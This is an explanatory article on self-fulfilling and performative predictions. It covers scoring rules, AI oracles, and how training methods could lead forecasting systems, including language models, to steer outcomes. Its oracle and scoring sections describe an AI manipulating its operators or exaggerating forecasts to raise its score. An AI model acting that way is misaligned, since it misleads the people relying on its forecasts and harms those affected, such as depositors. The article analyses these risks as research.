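# Self-fulfilling predictions, counterfactual oracles and language models

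## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A self-fulfilling prediction is a forecast that comes true at least partly because people heard it and acted on it. A self-defeating prediction fails for the same reason. Sociologists and economists have studied both for about a century, mostly focusing on human forecasters such as pollsters and central banks. In the 2010s, writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence imagined a machine that only answers questions, and asked what would happen if many people acted on its forecasts while its builders rewarded it for being right. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have since made the question less hypothetical.

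### Merton's bank

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented bank that is solvent and well run in 1932. One Wednesday a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, the queues frighten others into joining, and by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false view of a situation that provokes new behaviour, which makes the view true. He added that whoever spread the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof they were right all along. By contrast, he noted, astronomers' predictions about Halley's comet do not change its orbit. A footnote mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that stops itself from coming true.

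Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the outset, which is hard to establish when the situation has no settled state before the belief affects it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, therefore replaced falsity with a counterfactual test: had the person believed something else, the outcome would have differed. For example, a teacher who thinks a pupil is gifted gives that pupil harder material and more encouragement, and the pupil does well. If the pupil would have turned out mediocre had the teacher expected that, the belief caused the result. Biggs also required that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the causation and think the belief merely reflects the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know that this is why, so the convention does not count as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

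An observer who sees only the forecast and the outcome cannot apply this test, since banks also fail because they are insolvent and some pupils do well because they are gifted. Experiments can separate a belief's effect from these other causes. Biggs describes a design from pain research in which doctors give one group a painkiller openly and another group the same drug covertly, through a drip that is already running. The difference in pain between the groups measures the effect of patients' belief that they are being treated. The counterfactual oracle, the best-known safety proposal for forecasting machines, also depends on hiding information, namely the forecast.

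### Can a public forecast be correct?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued roughly that if people react to forecasts, each new forecast changes the outcome, so the forecaster can never catch up. One of his illustrations was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride to the terminus, Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty should foresee that, so Holmes should ride on after all, and so on without end. Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting with the tools of theory and statistics was impossible in principle. *Geschichte der quantitativen Konjunkturprognose-Evaluation in Deutschland* (Antholz, 2006) says this conclusion shaped German economic thought for decades.

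Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon, who worked on election polls, in the same year. Their argument can be shown on a graph. A forecaster publishes a probability p for some event, and the response function f gives the event's true probability, f(p), once people have read p. The graph has p on the horizontal axis and f(p) on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line marking the points where the two are equal. Where the curve meets the diagonal, p is a fixed point, meaning that the forecast is still correct after publication.

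The table gives three response functions, with numbers invented for illustration.

| Published forecast | Comet returns | Side road jams | Bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 80% | 5% |
| 25% | 99% | 65% | 19% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 99% | 35% | 81% |
| 100% | 99% | 20% | 95% |

The comet's curve is a level line. It crosses the diagonal once, at 99%, and a forecaster can ignore the audience.

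The road's curve slopes downwards because drivers who read that a road will jam take another one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case, in which a navigation system recommends the fastest way home from a concert and so many drivers follow the advice that the route stops being the fastest. In the table, the true chance of a jam is 32% when the announced chance is 80%, and 50% when the announced chance is 50%. So even a self-defeating process has a forecast that stays accurate once it is published.

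For the bank, the curve is S-shaped (here f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9(3p² − 2p³)) and crosses the diagonal three times, at about 6%, 50% and 94%. A forecaster could therefore say either 6% or 94% about the same bank on the same morning and be right.

AI safety writers often call every fixed point a self-fulfilling prediction. This usage is looser than Merton's because it includes the comet forecast. In machine learning, the usual term for a prediction that changes the probability of its own outcome is "performative prediction", after the philosophers' "performative utterance", a sentence such as "I apologise" that does something by being said.

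The responses of a real audience rarely all push in the same direction. Patomäki, in *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, gives the example of a central bank that forecasts higher inflation. Workers ask for higher wages and firms raise prices, which pushes inflation up, while the government and the bank take countermeasures that push it down. The slope of f depends on which response is stronger. Polls could also have either effect, since voters may move to a party that is ahead or to one that is behind. The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found the first effect and no sign of the second, though it measured stated intentions rather than votes. Some forecasts are meant to be self-defeating. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that staff can help them graduate.

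The 1954 proofs show that at least one crossing must exist under mild conditions. For a single probability, the curve starts on or above the diagonal, because f(0) is at least 0, and ends on or below it, because f(1) is at most 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used, extends this to many quantities at once. According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), Grunberg and Modigliani needed only that the response be continuous and bounded, and they inferred that the real difficulty is private prediction, which means knowing what would happen if the forecaster kept quiet.

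The proof that a correct public forecast exists refutes Morgenstern's impossibility claim, but it does not show what that forecast is. Palacio-Vera points out that to find the fixed point, the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the announcement. A different level of trust moves the fixed point. The result also does not carry over to every economic model. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data. The proof also assumes that the response function is continuous. If everybody evacuates once the announced risk reaches 50% and nobody does below it, the curve can jump over the diagonal, leaving no announcement that would prove correct.

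Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, addresses both the jumps and the search. He proves that if the forecaster can randomise among announcements and learn from observed outcomes, an efficient procedure finds forecasts that pass a chosen set of statistical tests of accuracy, however erratic the response. In the evacuation example, the forecaster would alternate between just under and just over 50% and be right on average. But he also proves that such forecasts can be close to useless, because a predictor can match the outcomes it induces and still explain none of the variation in them, even when other forecasts would have led to far more predictable outcomes. In the bank example, forecasts of 50% and 6% are both correct, but the first leaves the bank as likely to fail as not, while the second leaves it fairly safe.

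### Scoring a forecaster

Correctness over many forecasts is one standard. To train or pay a forecaster, one also needs a number for each forecast, and a scoring rule supplies it. The quadratic score, which meteorologists know in a slightly different form as the Brier score, gives 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it does not. Suppose the event has probability q whatever the forecaster announces. The expected score then works out as

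1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the middle term, which is zero when p = q and lowers the score otherwise. If q is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.79 on average and a forecast of 90% scores 0.75. A rule that gives honest forecasts the highest average score is called a proper scoring rule.

The proof treats q as a constant. When q is f(p), the forecaster's announcement also changes the last term, which measures how uncertain the outcome is, so the guarantee no longer holds. In the bank example, honesty also doesn't determine a single forecast, because three different probabilities would each be true if announced. The forecaster needs some other criterion to choose among them.

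### Why anyone wanted an oracle

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system restricted to answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), amid worry that nobody knew how to specify goals that would stay safe in a very capable machine acting freely in the world. A machine that only answers questions looks easier to contain, because its operators can deny it a network connection and any means of moving things, and people decide what to do with each answer. In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared oracles with "genies", which carry out commands one at a time, and "sovereigns", which pursue broad aims on their own initiative.

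Neither work treated the restriction as a guarantee of safety, because people still read the answers, and an oracle capable enough to be useful might manipulate the people who run it. Bostrom considered an oracle that slants its answers to serve a hidden goal, and suggested building several oracles with different code and information and comparing their answers.

Self-fulfilling forecasts pose a different difficulty, because they need neither a hidden aim nor a false statement. An oracle with a long record of success could give a certain bank a 94% chance of failing this month and be right because people acted on the forecast. Comparing oracles would not reveal the problem if they all settled on the same number. A good record makes the problem worse, because people act more on forecasts they trust, so the response function becomes less flat as the oracle becomes more useful. Rewarding the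 oracle for accuracy might also favour whichever forecast makes the world easiest to predict.

### From oracles to language models

The early writers had no particular machine in mind, but the systems people consult today are language models. These are large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numerical settings. Developers build them in stages. In pretraining, the network reads an enormous quantity of text and, at each point, assigns probabilities to the possible next words or word fragments. An algorithm then adjusts the settings to raise the probability of the word or fragment that came next in the text. Many developers add midtraining, which continues this process on a smaller, selected mix of text. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. The network imitates examples of good replies and then goes through reinforcement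 learning, in which it produces answers or carries out tasks and the algorithm strengthens the behavior that received high ratings. A forecast from a finished model therefore reflects several kinds of training, only some of which reward prediction.

With such systems, it is easy to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that **a forecast influences its outcome** is about the audience and the world, and it holds whenever the response function is not flat. It implies nothing about the forecaster. The rumour that ruined Merton's bank had no aim, and a navigation system can jam a road even if its designers never considered how drivers would react. Researchers establish influence by varying what people read and observing what happens.

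**A predictor chooses a forecast because the forecast will influence the outcome.** This claim is about how the forecast was produced, and it requires that the predictor, or the process that trained it, would have arrived at a different forecast if the audience had reacted differently and all other evidence had been the same. Even a forecast at a fixed point does not show this. A predictor might publish 94% because it believes a panic is already under way, or because 94% scores well once published. Early fears about oracles were about this kind of choice, and a predictor can have a record of accurate, influential forecasts without making it.

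**A system comes to behave as text describes it.** This influence comes through training data and doesn't require a reader to act on a forecast. Pretraining text contains a great deal of fiction and argument in which AI systems deceive or attack their makers. A model that learns from such text might come to treat this as the way an AI behaves, a possibility known as self-fulfilling misalignment. As with Merton's bank, a description helps to bring about what it describes, but most of this text never forecast anything, and no scoring rule rewarded its writers for accuracy. Self-fulfilling misalignment could therefore still occur if the reward for influential forecasts were removed, and taking the stories out of the training text would not stop an oracle from gaining by steering its readers.

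## Which forecast earns the best score

The guarantee behind proper scoring rules depends on the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the predicted event. John McCarthy, one of the theory's founders, stated this assumption in 1956. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes the passage and notes that most later work assumes the same. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues dropped the assumption and studied what a forecaster would then report.

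Oesterheld and colleagues model an expert, either a person or an AI system, who publishes a probability p for some event. The event then has probability f(p), and the expert receives a proper score once the outcome is known. The expert knows f, but the person paying for the forecast does not. The expert's expected score is S(p, f(p)), so p affects it both directly and by changing the probability of the event. A report is performatively optimal if no other report has a higher expected score. It is honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the probability the expert assigns to the event after publishing it. Oesterheld and colleagues found that performatively optimal reports are not, in general, honest.

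### Accuracy against predictability

They use a stretched version of the quadratic score, which doubles the earlier one and subtracts 1. The stretching makes no difference to which report wins. The expected score is

1 − 2(p − f(p))² − 2f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The middle term penalizes error and the last term penalizes uncertainty. When the audience responds to the forecast, the expert can accept some error to make the event more predictable.

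Suppose an event has a 70% chance if the expert announces 70%, and each further point in the announcement adds a quarter of a point to the true chance, so f(p) = 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7). The only fixed point is 70%, and announcing it earns 0.58 on average. If the expert announces 71% instead, the true chance rises to 70.25%. The forecast is now off by three quarters of a point, which lowers the average score by only about 0.0001 because the penalty depends on the square of the error. The uncertainty penalty falls by about 0.0020, almost 18 times as much. Further increases raise the average score until the announcement reaches 80%, where the true chance is 72.5%, the score is 0.59, and the forecast is 7.5 points too high.

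Calculus gives a general condition for the quadratic score. Whenever the best report lies strictly between 0% and 100%, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function at p. The error is therefore the strength of the audience's response multiplied by the forecast's distance from even odds. In the example this is 0.25 × 0.3, or 7.5 points.

The condition also implies that an expert exaggerates towards certainty if a higher forecast makes the event more likely. If a higher forecast makes the event less likely, as when drivers avoid a road that is expected to jam, the slope is negative and the expert hedges towards 50%. With a slope of −0.25 and the same fixed point of 70%, the best report is 66.7%, and the event happens 70.8% of the time.

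### Beyond the quadratic score

Changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem. A rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule and every forecast other than complete certainty, there is a response function that makes that forecast the only fixed point but still gives a different report a higher score.

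Their proof starts from an imaginary audience that makes every forecast accurate, so that f(p) = p. Forecasts then differ only in their expected score. Under any strictly proper rule, this score is a strictly convex function of the forecast, so for any forecast short of certainty, some other forecast scores higher. The proof then changes the audience very slightly, so that the original forecast becomes the only fixed point. The scores hardly change, so the other forecast still scores higher even though it is now slightly inaccurate.

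A second theorem shows that such cases are typical. For a smooth response function drawn at random from a sufficiently varied family, the probability that the best report is also a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% is zero. The two can coincide only if the audience's response is locally flat at the fixed point, or if the fixed point is the least rewarding honest forecast, which is 50% under the quadratic score. The side road in the earlier table is an exception because its only fixed point is exactly 50%. The theorem does not cover forecasts of 0% and 100%, which can be both honest and optimal.

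An expert can announce a forecast far from the honest one and still have a small error. One of the response functions in the paper's appendix has a single fixed point at 80%, and below it the true chance falls by 0.97 points for each point taken off the announcement. Announcing 80% earns 0.68 under the quadratic score. Announcing 0% lowers the true chance to 2.4% and earns 0.952. A client who checked the record would see that the forecaster was off by 2.4 points, but not that the event would have had an 80% chance after the honest forecast.

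### A bank run

With several fixed points the expert also has a choice among honest reports. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. The paper gives the function and these fixed points, and the scores can be calculated from them.

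At a fixed point, the error penalty disappears and the score is 1 − 2p(1 − p). A forecast of 90% earns 1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a forecast of 10% earns the same. The 60% forecast earns 1 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52.

If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the product becomes 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.036, and 1.5 times this is 0.054, so the true chance of a run is 94.6%. The error penalty is 2 × 0.054², or about 0.006. The uncertainty penalty is 2 × 0.946 × 0.054, or about 0.102. Subtracting both from 1 gives a score of 0.892, which is higher than any honest forecast earns.

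| Published chance of a run | True chance | Error penalty | Uncertainty penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.005 | 0.151 | 0.844 |
| 10% (honest) | 10% | 0 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0 | 0.480 | 0.520 |
| 90% (honest) | 90% | 0 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 95% | 92.8% | 0.001 | 0.134 | 0.865 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.006 | 0.102 | 0.892 |

A forecast of 100% earns the best score, even though it overstates the chance of a run. A run is more than nine times as likely after this forecast as it would be after the honest forecast of 10%.

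The quadratic score treats a run and a quiet month alike, so the expert prefers the run only because of how readers react. The chance of a run never drops below about 8%, however reassuring the published forecast is, while an alarming forecast can bring the chance of a quiet month down to 5.4%. The expert scores better when the outcome is more certain, and readers can make a run more certain than a quiet month. If readers reacted in the opposite pattern, the same expert would overstate the bank's safety and depositors would be better off, but the score can't be used to tell which case applies.

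The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to what happened. Developers minimise the negative of this score when they train language models to predict text. A forecast of 100% that fails scores minus infinity, so an expert under this rule never claims certainty unless the event is certain. This changes little in the bank example, where the best report is about 97% and the true chance of a run is then about 94%.

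### How large the error can be

For two outcomes under the quadratic score, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best report differs from the true probability by at most half the steepest slope of the response function. If the slope is at most 0.25, the error is at most 12.5 points. If the slope is at most 0.01, so that a 100-point change in the forecast moves the probability by at most one point, the error is at most half a point. When the steepest slope L is below 1, the best report is also within L/(2(1 − L)) of the only fixed point, which is about 17 points for a slope of 0.25. The logarithmic score has a tighter limit on the error, about 0.22 times the steepest slope.

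These are worst cases, so the researchers also ran simulations. For two outcomes, they used straight-line response functions with slopes from 0 to 1 and tried every possible position for the fixed point. The largest errors under the quadratic score matched the theoretical limit up to a slope of 0.5, where the limit is 25 points. At steeper slopes the errors shrank, although the expert was no more honest. The best report at those slopes is always 0% or 100%, but the audience follows it so closely that the exaggeration nearly comes true.

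For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear response functions, of which 948 produced a result within the time limit. They measured the gap between the reported and true probabilities as a Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences). The gap averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. The average distance from the fixed point was 0.15. The theoretical upper limit on the gap was much too high in these cases, exceeding the actual gap by 0.40 on average. The size of the gap correlated more strongly with the position of the fixed point (0.41) than with the strength of the audience's response (0.31).

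The paper describes errors above 5 to 10% as common in this toy setting. That frequency depends on how the response functions were drawn, and nobody knows whether real audiences' responses resemble random matrices. Most published forecasts probably affect their outcomes very little. If so, the limits above are more useful than the error frequency.

### Changing the scoring rule

If the designer cannot stop the forecast from influencing the outcome, they might still choose a scoring rule that makes the distortion negligible. The error in the best-scoring report is the slope of the response function times a ratio that depends on the rule. This ratio is the rate at which an honest forecast's expected score rises as the forecast becomes more extreme, divided by the rate at which the penalty for misreporting grows. For the quadratic score it is p − ½, which is large near certainty.

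Oesterheld and colleagues construct a proper rule from an exponential function, e^(Kp), for which the ratio is 1/K at every forecast. The error can be made as small as desired by choosing a large enough K. K must be at least 25 to keep the error within one percentage point when the slope is at most 0.25, and at least 100 when the slope can be as high as 1.

The drawback is that the stakes are very uneven. The penalty for a given small misreport is e^(K/6) times as large near a probability of two thirds as near one half, a factor of about 64 for K = 25 and about 17 million for K = 100. The paper compares this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for precision near two thirds and a few cents near one half. An AI system trained on such a rule, according to the paper, might predict probabilities near one half much worse. It also proves that every rule with the same guarantee has this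 defect, because the imbalance must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

A nearly honest expert still has to choose among fixed points. Under the exponential rule, an honest forecast scores better the higher its probability, so with a large K the expert reports roughly a 90% chance of a run if the newspaper scores the event "there is a run", and roughly a 90% chance of no run if it scores "there is no run". A designer could always label the good outcome as the event, but would need to know in advance, for every question, which outcome is good, and the expert would still gain by making that outcome happen.

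This repair fails when there are three or more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any given strength of response, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. With two outcomes, a report can move only up or down, and a steeply curved rule penalizes any such movement. With three, a report is a point in a triangle, and the triangle has contour lines along which all honest reports earn the same score. The proof uses an audience that responds to a step along a contour by moving the real probabilities to a higher-scoring contour, where outcomes are easier to predict. The expert then gains more from the audience's response than they lose by misreporting.

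The theorem makes some error unavoidable, but that error may be small. When the slope is small, the construction in the proof gives a minimum error, measured as a Euclidean distance, of roughly 0.013 times the slope. The true minimum could be larger, but this result alone rules out only a perfect scoring rule and leaves room for a fairly good one.

Regularisation, a standard machine learning technique that penalises extreme models, can shrink a similar gap in other settings. The paper rejects it here because the modified scoring rule would no longer be proper, so even someone forecasting a comet, which the forecast can't affect, would have a reason to misreport.

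### Accurate forecasts without the best score

One could instead require only that forecasts match outcomes, even if they don't earn the best score. The randomised procedure in Perdomo's 2025 paper does this by publishing forecasts round after round, checking for systematic gaps between forecasts and outcomes, and adjusting the next forecast to offset them. The final predictor picks one of its earlier prediction rules at random each time. The remaining miscalibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n rounds, the usual rate when forecasts have no influence. The result requires only that outcomes are bounded and that forecasts, which may change the outcomes, don't change the background information they draw on, such as a patient's age or smoking history.

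The forecasts that this procedure finds are "performatively stable", which means that no predictor in a chosen comparison group would have done better on the outcomes that these forecasts brought about. This comparison holds the outcomes fixed, whereas performative optimality lets them vary with the predictor. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under a strictly proper rule, a single published probability is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. In their game-theoretic description, a stable forecaster and the world are like two players who move at the same time, each making the best reply to the other, while an optimal forecaster moves first and plans for the world's reply.

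The random choice among rules is essential to Perdomo's guarantee. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once predictions influence the data more than a certain threshold, finding a single stable model that does not randomise is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known fast algorithm. Farina and Perdomo (2026) showed in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that randomising avoids this difficulty for a wide class of learning methods, even when predictions also change the background information. The method only needs to have "no regret", meaning that its long-run average loss is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. A random mixture of the models it produced along the way is then stable.

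Stable forecasts can still be poor, and Perdomo gives an extreme example. The true probability is one point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts. As in the evacuation example, the curve jumps over the diagonal at 50%. A forecaster that alternates between 50% and slightly above 50% passes every test based on a continuous function of the forecast. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. If the forecaster announces 0% or 100% instead, the true probability moves to within one point of the forecast and the expected squared error falls to 0.01.

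Perdomo argues from this that a good predictor in a social setting should steer outcomes as well as match them. Oesterheld and colleagues regard the same incentive as a hazard, because the AI system would choose what happens to people based on its own score. The mathematics of the two papers is compatible, but they differ on who should steer outcomes. Schools that predict which pupils will graduate do want the forecast to change the result. But in Perdomo's example 0% and 100% score equally well, so if the event were graduation, squared error would give no reason to prefer a school where everyone graduates to one where almost nobody does. He notes that a designer can choose a loss function that rewards the desired outcome directly. The designer would then be training something closer to a policy than a forecast, and would need another reason to trust its predictions.

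Strong influence also limits forecasts that give a set of possible outcomes meant to contain the true one with, say, 90% probability. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), when outcomes respond strongly enough to the forecast, no procedure can both guarantee that probability and keep the sets small enough to be informative, though calibrated probabilities remain achievable.

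### What the expert has to know

The expert overstates the bank forecast because it knows the response function and picks the report that maximises its expected score. If it knew how readers react but simply reported what it believed, it would stop at a fixed point. It would have no reason to exaggerate if it wanted the highest score without knowing that anyone reads the forecast.

An expert could learn the response function by reasoning about the audience or from experience, but experience may be slow. In the example with a single fixed point at 70%, the exaggerated forecast of 80% earns only 0.01 more on average than the honest one, and individual scores vary by far more than that depending on whether the event happens. Someone who tried both reports on similar events would need about 17,000 forecasts of each kind before the expected difference was twice its standard error. In the bank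 example, the difference in score between announcing 90% and 100% is larger, so about 340 of each would be enough. Few institutions publish hundreds of forecasts about near-identical bank runs, so an expert that exploited its readers in such a case would probably have worked out their reactions in some other way.

If depositors discover that the newspaper inflates its figures, they will discount them, which changes both the response function and the best report. A client who knew the function could convert an announced 100% back to 94.6%, but in the model the client doesn't know it. Publishing a correction would add another forecast, and depositors would react to that too.

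Finally, the model has one expert facing one scoring rule. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) studies whether scoring several predictors against each other removes the incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues also take the expert's goal as given, leaving aside how training might produce a system that pursues its score in this way. They do mention that an AI system trained only to match historical data may never learn to take the effects of its own predictions into account.

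## How training could lead to self-fulfilling forecasts

The expert in the bank example can find the best-scoring report because it knows how readers react. Developers of forecasting systems rarely have a response function that describes those reactions, so they fit a model to past outcomes or reward it for forecasts that score well. What the model learns to forecast depends on which method they use and on whether its own forecasts could have affected the outcomes.

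In October 2019 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a machine that answers all kinds of forecasting questions and learns from its errors. It is the highest-rated post in LessWrong's index of writing on self-fulfilling and self-refuting prophecies. In the story, an intern points out that several different forecasts could each prove correct once published, so the machine must choose among them. A mathematician says that the machine only adjusts its outputs to resemble what it has observed, which could lead it to a self-fulfilling forecast but could also keep it changing its forecast without ever settling on one. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit by making surprising things happen. Demski did not fully endorse any of these views, and later said he meant the ending partly to show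 that none of the characters got it right.

### Refitting to influenced outcomes

Suppose the newspaper in the bank example covers many similar banks and publishes one probability of a run for all of them. At the end of each month, the editors replace that probability with the share of banks that had a run, without considering how readers react to the forecast. With enough banks, that share is f(p), so each forecast is the response function applied to the previous one. The table shows the successive forecasts for the bank-run function, which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%.

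| Months of refitting | Starting at 50% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 36.7% | 78.1% |
| 6 | 26.3% | 82.4% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 85.8% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 88.0% |
| 12 | 10.3% | 89.1% |

The two newspapers differed only in their first forecast. After a year, both have good forecasting records, but the banks covered by the second are almost nine times as likely to suffer a run.

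The slope of f at each fixed point explains the pattern. Each month of refitting multiplies a small gap between the forecast and a nearby fixed point by roughly that slope, which is 0.4 at 10%, 0.64 at 90% and about 1.2 at 60%. Gaps around 10% and 90% therefore shrink, while a forecast slightly off 60% moves further away. Refitting doesn't involve comparing scores, so the forecast would move towards a fixed point in the same way even if a better-scoring forecast were available.

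Refitting can also fail to settle. Suppose drivers react so strongly to traffic forecasts that each extra percentage point in the announced chance of a jam lowers the true chance by 1.2 points, with a fixed point at 50%. A forecast of 60% leads to jams 38% of the time, so the next forecast is 38%, which leads to jams 64% of the time. The swings grow until the forecasts alternate between 0% and 100%. If the forecaster instead averages all past outcomes, each new outcome moves the forecast less, and it settles at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when procedures such as repeated refitting, repeated gradient steps and prediction markets do settle, they settle at or near fixed points.

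Vanessa Kosoy sketched a proof for a simpler model in a comment on John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), a reply to Demski's story. Her predictor outputs either "A" or "B", at random according to its current beliefs. A happens 99% of the time when it outputs A, and B always happens when it outputs B. The predictor wrongly assumes that A has a constant frequency that its outputs can't affect, and it estimates this frequency by Bayesian updating. If a share b of its outputs are B, the share of B outcomes is b + 0.01(1 − b), which is larger than b unless b is 1. Kosoy concluded that the predictor ends up always outputting B, provided its initial beliefs do not rule out any range of frequencies.

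This result describes the limit, which the predictor could take extremely long to approach. If the predictor weights all past outcomes equally and has no initial bias, it still predicts A about 44% of the time on average after a million rounds. Each halving of that share requires roughly 10³⁰ times as many observations as before. A predictor refitted each time to only a large batch of recent outcomes would halve it in about 70 refits. So the speed of this drift depends heavily on both the audience and how quickly training discards old data.

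In the same comments, Demski described a person who tends to do whatever the predictor forecasts, as long as they can understand how to do it. The first forecasts make this person's behavior slightly more regular, the predictor learns the regularities, and its next forecasts reinforce them. Forecasts that work well as instructions are the most likely to persist. Demski argued that the person and the learning algorithm together carry out something like a search for a fixed point, although neither is searching for one on its own.

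### What the gradient leaves out

Most modern systems learn by gradient descent. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the model's settings would change its score, then moves the settings slightly in the direction that improves it. For a forecast that influences its own outcome, this calculation could include two effects. Under the quadratic score from the previous section, raising p slightly changes the expected score at the rate

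4(f(p) − p) + 2(2p − 1)f′(p).

The term 4(f(p) − p) measures the gain from moving the forecast closer to the true probability while that probability is held fixed. The term 2(2p − 1)f′(p) measures the gain from the audience's response, which makes the outcome more or less predictable.

Ordinary training includes only the accuracy term. When the algorithm computes the gradient, the outcome is already stored as a number y, equal to 1 if there was a bank run and 0 if not. The algorithm differentiates the score while treating y as a constant, which gives 4(y − p), and this averages out to 4(f(p) − p). The program has no formula linking the forecast to readers, their withdrawals and the outcome, so it cannot differentiate along that path. When programmers block such a path deliberately, they call it a stop-gradient.

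Without the influence term, the average update is zero only where f(p) = p, so training can settle only at a fixed point (or get stuck at 0% or 100%). The same is true of other smooth, strictly proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, whose average update is (f(p) − p)/(p(1 − p)). With both terms, the average update under the Brier score is zero where p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½). The best-scoring report also satisfies this condition if it lies strictly between 0% and 100%.

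For the bank-run function, the two kinds of update lead to different forecasts, even from the same starting point.

| Starting forecast | Accuracy term only | Both terms | Comparing all forecasts by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 3% | 100% |
| 55% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

If a newspaper starts with a forecast of 55% and is trained by ordinary gradient descent, its forecast moves down to an honest 10%. If it followed the full gradient instead, its forecast would rise to 100% and cause a bank run almost every time. The full gradient does not always lead to the best score, though. Starting from 40%, the forecast falls to about 3%, which scores 0.844, and stays there because any small change would lower the score. A search that tries every forecast finds the best one, 100%, which scores 0.892.

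A developer could include the influence term by building a model of the audience and differentiating through it, which would have to be done on purpose. Reinforcement learning includes it automatically. In a simple version, the forecaster draws p at random with probability π(p), publishes it, waits for the outcome and receives a score. The algorithm then makes high-scoring forecasts more likely. On average it changes the forecaster's settings in the direction

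Σ S(p, f(p)) ∇π(p),

where ∇π(p) shows how the probability of choosing p changes with the settings. The slope of f does not appear, so the algorithm needs no theory of how readers behave. But every score S(p, f(p)) arrives after readers have reacted, so forecasts that made their outcomes more predictable get reinforced along with those that were simply accurate.

This distinction settles part of a dispute in the comments on John_Maxwell's post. John_Maxwell meant a system trained on a fixed list of past situations and outcomes, which its answers could not have changed. Lukas Finnveden imagined one that forecasts the real future and learns from what happens next. John_Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, and Finnveden agreed that this explained their disagreement. Finnveden had also described an algorithm that changes itself at random, in proportion to how wrong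 it was, until something works. He expected it to end up looking for fixed points.

Finnveden added that developers might move from one arrangement to the other without noticing, because training on fresh outcomes looks like training on old ones. Fresh outcomes make drift to a fixed point possible, but they do not by themselves supply the influence term, since gradient descent still treats each outcome as a constant. His trial-and-error algorithm would supply it, because it keeps whatever gets a low error after the audience has responded. It would therefore tend towards the best-scoring forecast, which is generally not a fixed point. In the bank example, that forecast is 100%.

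### The objection from local errors

A predictor could also score better by making later questions easier. For example, a text generator might produce a strange phrase followed by a long string of zeros, because the zeros are easy to predict. If gradient descent rewarded this, it would push a text predictor towards monotonous output.

A common objection is that gradient descent works against such behaviour. The strange phrase is a poor prediction where it occurs, so the algorithm lowers its probability. The zeros that follow are easy to predict, but the algorithm treats the preceding text as given when it scores them, so the phrase gets no credit for those easy predictions.

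One could reply that the behaviour might come from useful habits that training does reward. A capable predictor may learn to look for patterns in everything available to it, including its own processing, and to generate contexts that would explain the upcoming text. This could occasionally lead it to choose a context because it makes the rest of the text easy to predict. Training would penalise any such choice made during training, but the habits could persist if these choices were rare or occurred only afterwards. This is possible, but the argument does not show that it is likely.

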